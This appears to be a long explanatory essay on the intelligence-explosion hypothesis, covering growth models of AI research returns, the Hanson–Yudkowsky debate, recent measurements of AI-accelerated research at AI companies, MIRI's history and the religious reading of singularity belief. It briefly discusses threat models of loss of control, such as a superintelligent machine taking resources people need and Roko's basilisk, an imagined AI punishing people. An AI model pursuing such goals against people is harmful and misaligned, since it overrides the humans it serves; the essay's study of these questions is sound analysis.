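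Now suppose that AI does all the research. If A is the efficiency of AI software, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. Replacing S with A gives

- dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate, which is this divided by A, is A^(λ − β). It rises as technology improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research. Here is what happens if β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

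| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.15 years | 1 year | 0.87 years |
| Third doubling | 1.32 years | 1 year | 0.76 years |
| Tenth doubling | 3.5 years | 1 year | 0.29 years |
| First ten doublings together | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| All later doublings included | no finite total | no finite total | 7.7 years |

Very small differences in r therefore separate a process that gradually slows down from one that runs to infinity in the model. But even if r is below 1, progress could surge, because research effort could jump when AI takes over. Suppose r is 0.8, technology had been doubling every year, and AI suddenly provides a hundred times as much research effort as people did. Progress immediately becomes about 40 times faster. It then slows down, but in the model it takes about seven years to return to its old pace, and by then technology has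 improved a hundred-million-fold. Any realistic limit on technology would take effect long before that.

### How fast would it happen, and where?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these returns in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only humans build rockets. He inferred that modest changes to a mind can have huge effects. He also argued that an AI could rewrite the program that does its thinking, whereas the intelligence produced by evolution was never used to improve how evolution works.

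Hanson replied that useful ability comes mostly from many small innovations, which different people make and then sell or copy. A firm that tried to invent everything alone would fall behind the rest of the world, however clever it was. He therefore expected AI to speed up the whole economy over years, with many projects sharing the gains. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario had no real precedent.

Events since then have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Fairly simple learning methods have produced very general abilities, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But the systems needed enormous amounts of text written by other people and chips made by other companies, and several developers have stayed close to one another in capability. This is more like what Hanson described. Neither observation settles what happens after AI takes over the research, which it has not yet done.

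In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort applied to improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system supplies the effort itself and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth can be hyperbolic. In the model above, S^λ corresponds to optimisation power and A^(β−1) to recalcitrance.

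Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might be low around the human level, partly because a machine that had just learned to read properly could quickly absorb everything in the world's libraries. AI developers have since trained their systems on much of the public internet while those systems were still well below human level at many tasks. Most of this gain has therefore already come, over several years.

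### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and do not defend them adequately. An explosion requires rapid growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks the claim that this will happen is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that most of the evidence we have is against it.

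His best-known evidence comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had also fallen in farming and medicine, they found.

This is strong evidence that β is above zero, so Solomonoff's equations were too optimistic, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. When technology grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, which makes r about 5 for chips. The same economists' figures for the American economy as a whole imply an r of only about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases,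 so that fact alone can't establish whether r is above 1 for AI. Even a high r for chips doesn't guarantee an explosion, because new chips need new factories.

Thorstad also cites fields in which exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements. Chess is the usual example. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy shows that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially.

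The line is straight partly because of how chess players define the rating. A player 100 points ahead can expect to score 64%, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. A straight line in Elo points is therefore an exponential in odds. This is the problem of scale that Chalmers conceded. An explosion depends on how much an improved machine adds to the speed of research, and chess ratings don't measure that, since a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs.

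The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes this last point more generally in "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2017). Being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it, and progress in one need not bring progress in the other. This is a serious objection to any argument that infers an explosion from intelligence in general. It has less force for a system whose task is AI research, because the two abilities largely coincide in that case.

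Walsh also argues that nothing is special about human-level intelligence, so we have no reason to expect a sudden change when machines reach it. This seems right as a claim about intelligence. But people currently do AI research, so the point at which a machine can replace them is special.

Walsh also draws on the theory of computation to argue that some problems become so much harder with size that faster machines barely help. If a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. Walsh is right that no amount of self-improvement removes such limits. But human researchers face them too, and make progress by finding approximate answers or solving easier versions of the problem. The limits mean that a superintelligent machine could not do everything, but they don't show that machine intelligence would stop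 improving near the human level.

### Experiments, data and waiting

The growth model assumes that research needs only researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine what else could slow research down. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers and costs the same to run as it does today, a single leading company's chips could do the work of at least a million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

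These AI researchers would have to share the company's chips with their own experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of its models, and the rest into experiments. A huge workforce can test a huge number of ideas if small models are enough to test them reliably. But if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, each test needs more computing as models grow, and a million researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

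Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion in the second case. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have made the best attempt so far to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

Data may also be a problem. Chan and colleagues say that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems now learn largely from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can make a change and see whether the program runs better. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

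Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, a delay like that of building the chip factory in the example above. Developers can partly avoid it by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody has shown how much a model can be improved this way.

AI may also help with only part of the work, which would limit research just as it would limit the economy. If AI eliminates nearly all of one half of a system's computing but can't reduce the other half, the system becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at some parts of the research than others, so they expect growth spurts that end when the neglected parts limit progress. They also think AI might become very good at optimising AI without improving much at the wider range of tasks that matter to the economy,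 a possibility close to Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

### What the measurements show so far

Ege Erdil and colleagues made the first good estimates of r for software in 2024. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reports that they found values of about 1.25 in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, concludes from the same work that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

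A later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. In the table's example with r = 1.2, the same tenfold rise takes about seven years because growth starts more slowly. The suddenness of an explosion therefore depends on the initial growth rate as well as r.

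All these estimates use data from a period when people did the research, and they describe a future in which AI does all of it. For the present, we need to know how much AI already speeds the work up. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from their staff:

| Measure | Reported change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
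| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Effect of AI on technical workers' productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers, in a survey by the research group METR |
| Effect of Claude Mythos Preview on productivity | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running coding agents | Up a hundredfold in six months, by July 2026 | OpenAI |

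These figures are hard to interpret. A program can be eight times longer without being eight times more useful. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence of their effect today, but it is still a good reason to be careful with surveys.

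Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads while people supervise only at a high level. The share was under 1% in February 2026, about 1% in March and 26% in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings. But it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before, research would take 74% as long, so it would go about 35% faster. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace in this way. The index would be more worrying, or more exciting, if it kept rising at the same rate, because the last few per cent add the most speed. The same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up at 90% and a twentyfold one at 95%.

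Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out whether the feedback is strong enough. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This requires the product of three numbers to be above 1:

- **The return to research.** The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, counting both staff and computing. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives about 1.
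- **The effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities.** Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the score rises by about seven points.
- **The effect of AI's abilities on research.** This is the number that nobody has measured well.

With the first two numbers fixed, the third has to be at least 15%, meaning that each extra point on the index makes AI research 15% more productive. Seven points would then roughly triple research productivity, the increase needed to triple algorithmic efficiency again the following year. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has actually been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 9%, seven points slightly less than double research productivity, and the rest of the needed increase has had to come from more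 staff and more chips.

They conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration was under way, but that the figure has been rising and could pass the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues say much the same, but they cite this calculation as their evidence, so their paper isn't independent confirmation.

The conclusion also depends on the first number. Published estimates of how much more efficient algorithms become each year range from about 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. If the true figure is 2.5-fold, which one study found for the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. This rough calculation can therefore put the 9% estimate above or below the threshold, although Anthropic did not find that its own pace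 had doubled, which fits better with the higher thresholds.

AI companies could narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, since almost no data exist on spending on those systems. They also propose giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and comparing the results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

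## How did the idea reach the general public?

A few thousand enthusiasts, many of them in California, discussed the singularity in the 1990s. The idea reached a much wider public after 2005, through Kurzweil's books, a series of conferences and the press. The message changed as the idea spread. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at first wanted to hasten the singularity and later to make it safe, while Singularity University sold executives a milder version that hardly depended on superhuman machines. By late 2022, when ChatGPT made AI an everyday subject, most people who worried about superhuman machines had dropped the word "singularity" and talked about "superintelligence" and "existential risk" instead.

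### The extropians

In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow, two graduate students in Los Angeles, published 50 copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. *The Politics of Transhumanism* lists longer lives, greater human powers and expansion into space among their goals. More, born Max O'Connor, had changed his surname to remind himself to keep improving.

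The magazine led to an e-mail list in 1991 and a conference in 1994. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Subscriptions and fees seem to have paid for most of this. The great majority of extropians were radical libertarians who thought governments were holding technology back. The singularity was one of many interests, alongside cryonics, space development and smart drugs, but it was common enough that *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Krieger, Forste and colleagues) included the question of when it would occur.

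The mailing list mattered mostly because of who read it. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves a debate in which Vinge answered Hanson, and Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19, joined in. Bostrom and Sandberg also posted there. The press noticed the group too, and The Observer (1995) put More on its cover as the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic, thought readers could find extropian thinking in just about any issue of *Wired*.

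In 1991 an extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky narrowed it in 2000 to people who worked to bring one about. Kurzweil widened it again in 2005 to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, which could include readers of his book.

### From hastening the singularity to making it safe

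In July 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the initial funding. According to its own history, the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began with the goal of speeding up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral, so he saw no reason to wait. MIRI dates its change of direction to between 2000 and 2003.

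He gave up this view in stages. In 2001 he published a long text on how to make AI friendly, but he still didn't really believe the project could fail, as he recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He thought that if humanity survived, the singularity would happen and would be too smart to go wrong. In late 2002 he concluded that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been deadly if anyone had managed to build them. He decided not to write any code until he knew that it was safe.

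People often told Yudkowsky that a careful project would lose to a careless one. He answered that being the best available project doesn't help if your own design kills you. In the comments on his essay, the computer scientist Shane Legg objected that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would lose the race. Legg also thought that researchers would miss important problems without a concrete design to study. Yudkowsky was right that winning with a fatal design achieves nothing, but Legg's objection shows that one cautious group can't make the world safe by waiting. Two years later, Legg co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company.

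The institute's official mission changed along with its founder's views. The first four versions below summarise its tax forms, as quoted in the wiki Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the last comes from its present website:

| From | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Create a friendly AI that improves itself |
| 2007 | Develop safe AGI and build a research community around it |
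| 2010 | Work out the theory of safe self-improving AI, and help humanity survive future technology |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |
| 2020s | Persuade the world to stop developing AI until someone has solved the safety problem |

By 2010 the institute's message was very different from Kurzweil's. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) declined to say when an intelligence explosion would happen. They expected AI to depend mainly on new ideas in software, and doubted that Moore's law would produce it. They also argued that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous without hating people, because it might have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live.

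Outsiders often missed the difference between Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. He later admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview had gone badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

### The Singularity Summits

The mistake was easy to make because the institute had founded a conference with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, with the university's Symbolic Systems Program as co-host. Admission was free, and Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006) mentions about 1,800 seats and a waiting list. The speakers included Bostrom, More and the sceptical Hofstadter. The organisers' own announcement, Singularity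 Institute's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), used two meanings of the term, first defining the singularity as the creation of superintelligence and then quoting Kurzweil's definition of it as a period of very rapid technological change.

The Summit took place every year from 2006 to 2012, mostly in the San Francisco area and twice in New York. By 2009 it had become a paid event, and Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) counted more than 800 people in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The organisers promised talks by researchers and, in Singularity Summit's *Thinking About Thinking* (2009), a chance to network with "strategic business leaders". A reporter for The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, had expected grand statements about the movement's purpose but found mostly dry talks with slides, and many people seemed most excited during the breaks.

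Thiel was the most important early donor. In the winter of 2005–06 he matched other people's gifts to the institute up to $100,000, and he kept supporting it for about a decade. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match another $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. Thiel didn't share Yudkowsky's main worry. According to *DeepMind and Google*, he told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

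The Summit also helped DeepMind get its first funding. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis both spoke there in August 2010, and Hassabis approached Thiel at a party in Thiel's home, which most accounts connect with the event. Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Hassabis had prepared for a year and opened with a remark about chess, which Thiel loved. Thiel invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the first £2 million. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn explained that he invested only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

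DeepMind might have found other investors, but few people in 2010 would have funded a company that openly aimed at AGI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who by then wanted to slow the development of AGI, had done more than anyone else to speed it up, partly by helping DeepMind get funding.

### Singularity University and the sale of the name

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University in February 2009. It opened that summer at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley, with Google among its sponsors, but was never an accredited university. It taught that fast-improving technologies could solve humanity's biggest problems and would disrupt existing industries.

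The second half of that message sold well. MIT Technology Review's *For $14,000, a Weeklong Firehose of Silicon Valley Kool-Aid* (2017) describes a week of "exponential thinking" attended by 90 executives from finance, energy and other industries in January 2017. At full price, the week would have brought in about $1.3 million. One lecturer told them that the most significant event of 1989 was the memo proposing what became the World Wide Web, rather than the fall of the Berlin Wall. This is a modest form of accelerating change, which a company can act on without having any opinion about superhuman machines.

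In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit and, according to 33rd Square's blog post *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012), the rights to the name "Singularity Institute". The institute had decided it now had enough supporters, and its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced a move from outreach to research. The following month the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that it wanted to avoid confusion with the university, and that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". A commenter on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* welcomed the change because the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

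Larger donors followed, and by July 2022 the institute had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

### What the press and AI researchers made of it

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought fears about the idea to a wide readership in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He found its forecasts believable and alarming. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could copy themselves, and because small groups could make them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

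Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied in their 2010 paper that AI's benefits could be as enormous as its dangers, and that competition would make a worldwide treaty hard to enforce. Those difficulties remain, but the institute now asks the world to stop developing AI, which is close to what Joy proposed.

In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, devoted a special issue to the singularity. Vinge wrote about the signs to look for, Hanson wrote about the economics, and neuroscientists, a roboticist and several critics gave their views. Gordon Moore, who had formulated Moore's law, told the magazine he thought the singularity would never happen.

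AI researchers were also mostly sceptical. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of their American professional association, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Its interim report recorded general scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control, but recommended more research on how to keep complex systems from behaving unexpectedly. The *New York Times* reported on the meeting in July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which alone would have given readers almost the opposite impression of the panel's view.

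*Time* put the idea on its cover in February 2011 with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Inside, Lev Grossman called the singularity "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth". The cover featured Kurzweil's date and a promise of eternal life, but didn't mention machines designing better machines. The film *Transcendence* (2014), in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind is uploaded to a computer, also centred on the merging of people and machines.

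### Why "superintelligence" replaced "singularity"

In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote an article in the *Independent* tied to the film *Transcendence*. They warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They repeated Good's argument that machines could keep improving their own design, and mentioned in passing that Vinge had called the result a singularity.

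Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that July. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* credits the book with popularising the term. Bostrom had defined "existential risk" in a 2002 paper as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

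Good's argument hardly changed when writers adopted the newer terms. Nobody has measured why they changed their vocabulary, but the newer terms had clear advantages. Someone can worry about superintelligence without accepting Kurzweil's curve, his dates or his hope of merging with machines. "Existential risk" also grouped AI with pandemics and asteroid strikes, which scientists already studied. Cambridge University had set up a research centre for such risks in 2012. "Singularity" had three established meanings and had become the brand of what was effectively a business school.

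### Japan's "2045 problem"

In Japan, the word "singularity" remained linked to Kurzweil's date of 2045. The astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda published *The 2045 Problem* in late 2012. Its Japanese title follows the pattern of the "2000 problem", the usual Japanese name for the millennium bug, and so presents the singularity as a problem society should prepare for by a set date. In 2015 a study group at the communications ministry discussed the singularity as part of its work on the future of information technology. Much of the public debate was about jobs, and the economist Tomohiro Inoue argued for a basic income.

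The investor Masayoshi Son was much more enthusiastic. He cited the singularity as a reason SoftBank bought the British chip designer Arm for about £24 billion in 2016. The price was more than ten thousand times Thiel's first investment in DeepMind, although Arm was already a large and profitable company.

In Russia, the businessman Dmitry Itskov also set 2045 as a target for immortality. He founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to move human minds into artificial bodies, and Kurzweil spoke at its congress in New York in 2013. Readers in Japan and Russia therefore heard quite different messages about 2045.

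### ChatGPT and Hofstadter's change of mind

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People no longer had to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation, and warnings about more powerful machines became easier to take seriously. MIRI credits ChatGPT's success with starting a much wider discussion of human extinction, and moved much of its effort into addressing the public. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority but didn't mention the singularity.

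Hofstadter's change of mind attracted particular attention because he had examined the idea for so long. In 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford where Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy debated whether machines would replace people. In a 2007 interview he compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, because he found it hard to separate their sound ideas from their crazy ones. He expected machines to need hundreds of years to match human thought.

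In an interview published in the summer of 2023, he said that this belief had collapsed and that the experience was traumatic. He now thought that AI might soon be as far beyond us as we are beyond cockroaches. The change was less sudden than it looked, because in 2014 he had already told engineers at Google that he was terrified, mainly that simple methods might be enough to produce creativity. But as late as 2022 he published nonsensical answers from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI system, as evidence that it didn't understand what it was saying.

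Hofstadter's reversal is good evidence that language models did things much earlier than a serious theory of the mind had implied. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will set off an intelligence explosion, because he gave no new argument about machines improving themselves.

### How far did the idea spread?

The most careful study of early press coverage is Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million *New York Times* articles published since 1986. Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked the hopes and fears it expressed, using a list that included a good singularity, a harmful one, and good and bad ways of merging with AI.

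A paragraph counted as being about a subject if at least one worker marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on military uses of AI, about 81% of the marked paragraphs really were about that subject. Requiring two marks would have removed the wrongly marked paragraphs but missed 41% of the genuine ones.

The share of articles that mentioned AI was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Fear of losing control became more than three times as common in articles about AI as in the 1980s, though Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of it in the whole collection. Hopeful references to humans merging with AI also increased, but they don't report a clear trend for the singularity. The fears associated with the singularity had therefore spread more visibly than mentions of it by name.

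Better prosthetics could explain much of the rise in coverage of merging, because the category included robotic limbs for disabled people as well as transhumanism. The search would also have missed any article about the singularity that used none of the three search terms. Counting the word "singularity" in books or web searches wouldn't solve the problem, because the word is also used in mathematics and in writing about black holes.

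Opinion polls show that Americans became more concerned about AI after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In December 2022, two weeks after the release, 38% were more concerned than excited, almost the same as a year earlier. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and in 2025 it was still 50%. The question covers everything from job losses to fake videos, so it doesn't measure how many people expect superhuman machines.

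In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The group's choice of questions may have affected the answers, and people can want superhuman AI to be safe without believing it will arrive soon.

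## Is belief in the singularity a religion or an ideology?

Few people who expect a singularity worship anything or belong to a church, so their belief is a religion only in a loose sense. But the version that Moravec and Kurzweil popularized closely follows the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Belief in the singularity can also serve as an ideology, because anyone who thinks superhuman machines are inevitable has a reason to leave decisions and money to the people who build them. Neither comparison is evidence for or against the arrival of such machines.

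### The rapture for nerds

The best-known joke about the singularity calls it "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that God will lift the faithful up to heaven. People usually credit the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. That is nearly right, but *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi's review of MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), gives the phrase as "the Rapture for nerds". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later used the familiar wording as a book title. In a note on one of their stories in The Infinite Matrix (2006), Doctorow says they "nicked" it from MacLeod.

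The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the comparison seriously. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, lists three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. People feel alienated in the present world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect purified bodies in which to live there. His ancient sources include the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters and 1 Enoch, as well as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, which Jewish authors wrote after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. He compares them mainly with two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. The parallels drawn by Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, come to this:

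| | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and mortal |
| What will end it | God's plan, soon | Evolution and exponential technology, soon |
| The new world | A heavenly kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, spreading until the universe itself thinks |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Machine bodies, and later virtual ones |
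| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them so well that the copies count as the same people |

Kurzweil openly called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion, but he also insisted in 2005 that being a singularitarian was a matter of understanding, not faith. Moravec thought the worst thing about a person's death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".

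Kurzweil's singularity lacks an important element of the Christian apocalypse, the last judgement. In Revelation, God judges the dead and punishes the wicked, whereas Kurzweil expects the benefits to reach more or less everyone. The closest thing to a last judgement in singularity thinking is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum founded by Yudkowsky. In it, a future AI punishes people who knew that it might exist and didn't help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the idea never became part of the usual case for expecting a singularity.

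A good argument against the religious comparison is that ancient apocalyptic writers were certain the right side would win. Good, who compared humanity to lemmings in 1998, had no such confidence, and neither did Vinge. Geraci's pattern therefore fits Moravec and Kurzweil very well, but it fits many of the people who now warn about AI rather badly. It doesn't fully fit even all the writers Geraci discusses, since the engineer Kevin Warwick wanted people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Defenders of people who expect superintelligence often point out that many of them are afraid of it, but this is a weaker argument, since most of Revelation is about plagues, war and fire.

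Geraci used Japan to argue that a society's religion influences what people expect from machines. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, sacred power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. On this view, a robot can already be sacred, without any new world to come. But two years after Geraci's article, Matsuda's book on the "2045 problem" introduced Japanese readers to Kurzweil's date, so the idea can spread in a country without a Christian past. Geraci's contrast is still partly right, because much of the Japanese debate that followed was about jobs and very little was about eternal life.

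### Influence or only resemblance?

A resemblance between two ideas doesn't show that one came from the other. The historian David Noble tried to establish a line of descent in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that from the ninth century onward some Christian thinkers came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. He traced this hope through Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

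Noble's evidence is good for spaceflight. Wernher von Braun, who designed the rocket that took astronauts to the moon, was a devout Christian later in life, and the crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis while orbiting the moon. Noble's evidence is much weaker for AI, where many of the leading figures were atheists. He could show that they wrote about escaping the body in terms a medieval monk would have recognised, but they might have hoped for this simply because they didn't want to die.

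The British philosopher John Gray thinks that modern people often keep religious hopes after giving up religion. His book *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) tells the story of the Bolshevik engineer Leonid Krasin, who said in 1921 that science would one day be able to bring back the dead. When Lenin died three years later, Krasin tried to preserve the body by freezing it, but the equipment failed. Gray places Kurzweil in the same tradition. Krasin's story shows that convinced materialists can hope for resurrection, but it isn't evidence that believers in the singularity in California got the idea from him.

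In Russia the influence is easier to document. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect all its ancestors, and to settle other planets to make room for them. Historians later called him and several other thinkers the Russian cosmists. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky knew Fedorov as a teenager, while teaching himself science in the library where Fedorov worked. The anthropologist Anya Bernstein did fieldwork among cryonicists, transhumanists and followers of Fedorov in Moscow for *The Future of Immortality* (2019), and found that Russian immortalists invoke Fedorov as a forerunner. In the West, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel borrowed the name for *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), though his cosmism leaves out Fedorov's Christianity.

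Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was producing a layer of thought around the earth, which he called the noosphere. He expected human minds to converge on God at an "Omega Point", and in 1947 he suggested that the new electronic computers would help. The physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the term "Omega Point" in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), in which a vast computer at the end of the universe resurrects everyone who ever lived. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, also admired Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book.

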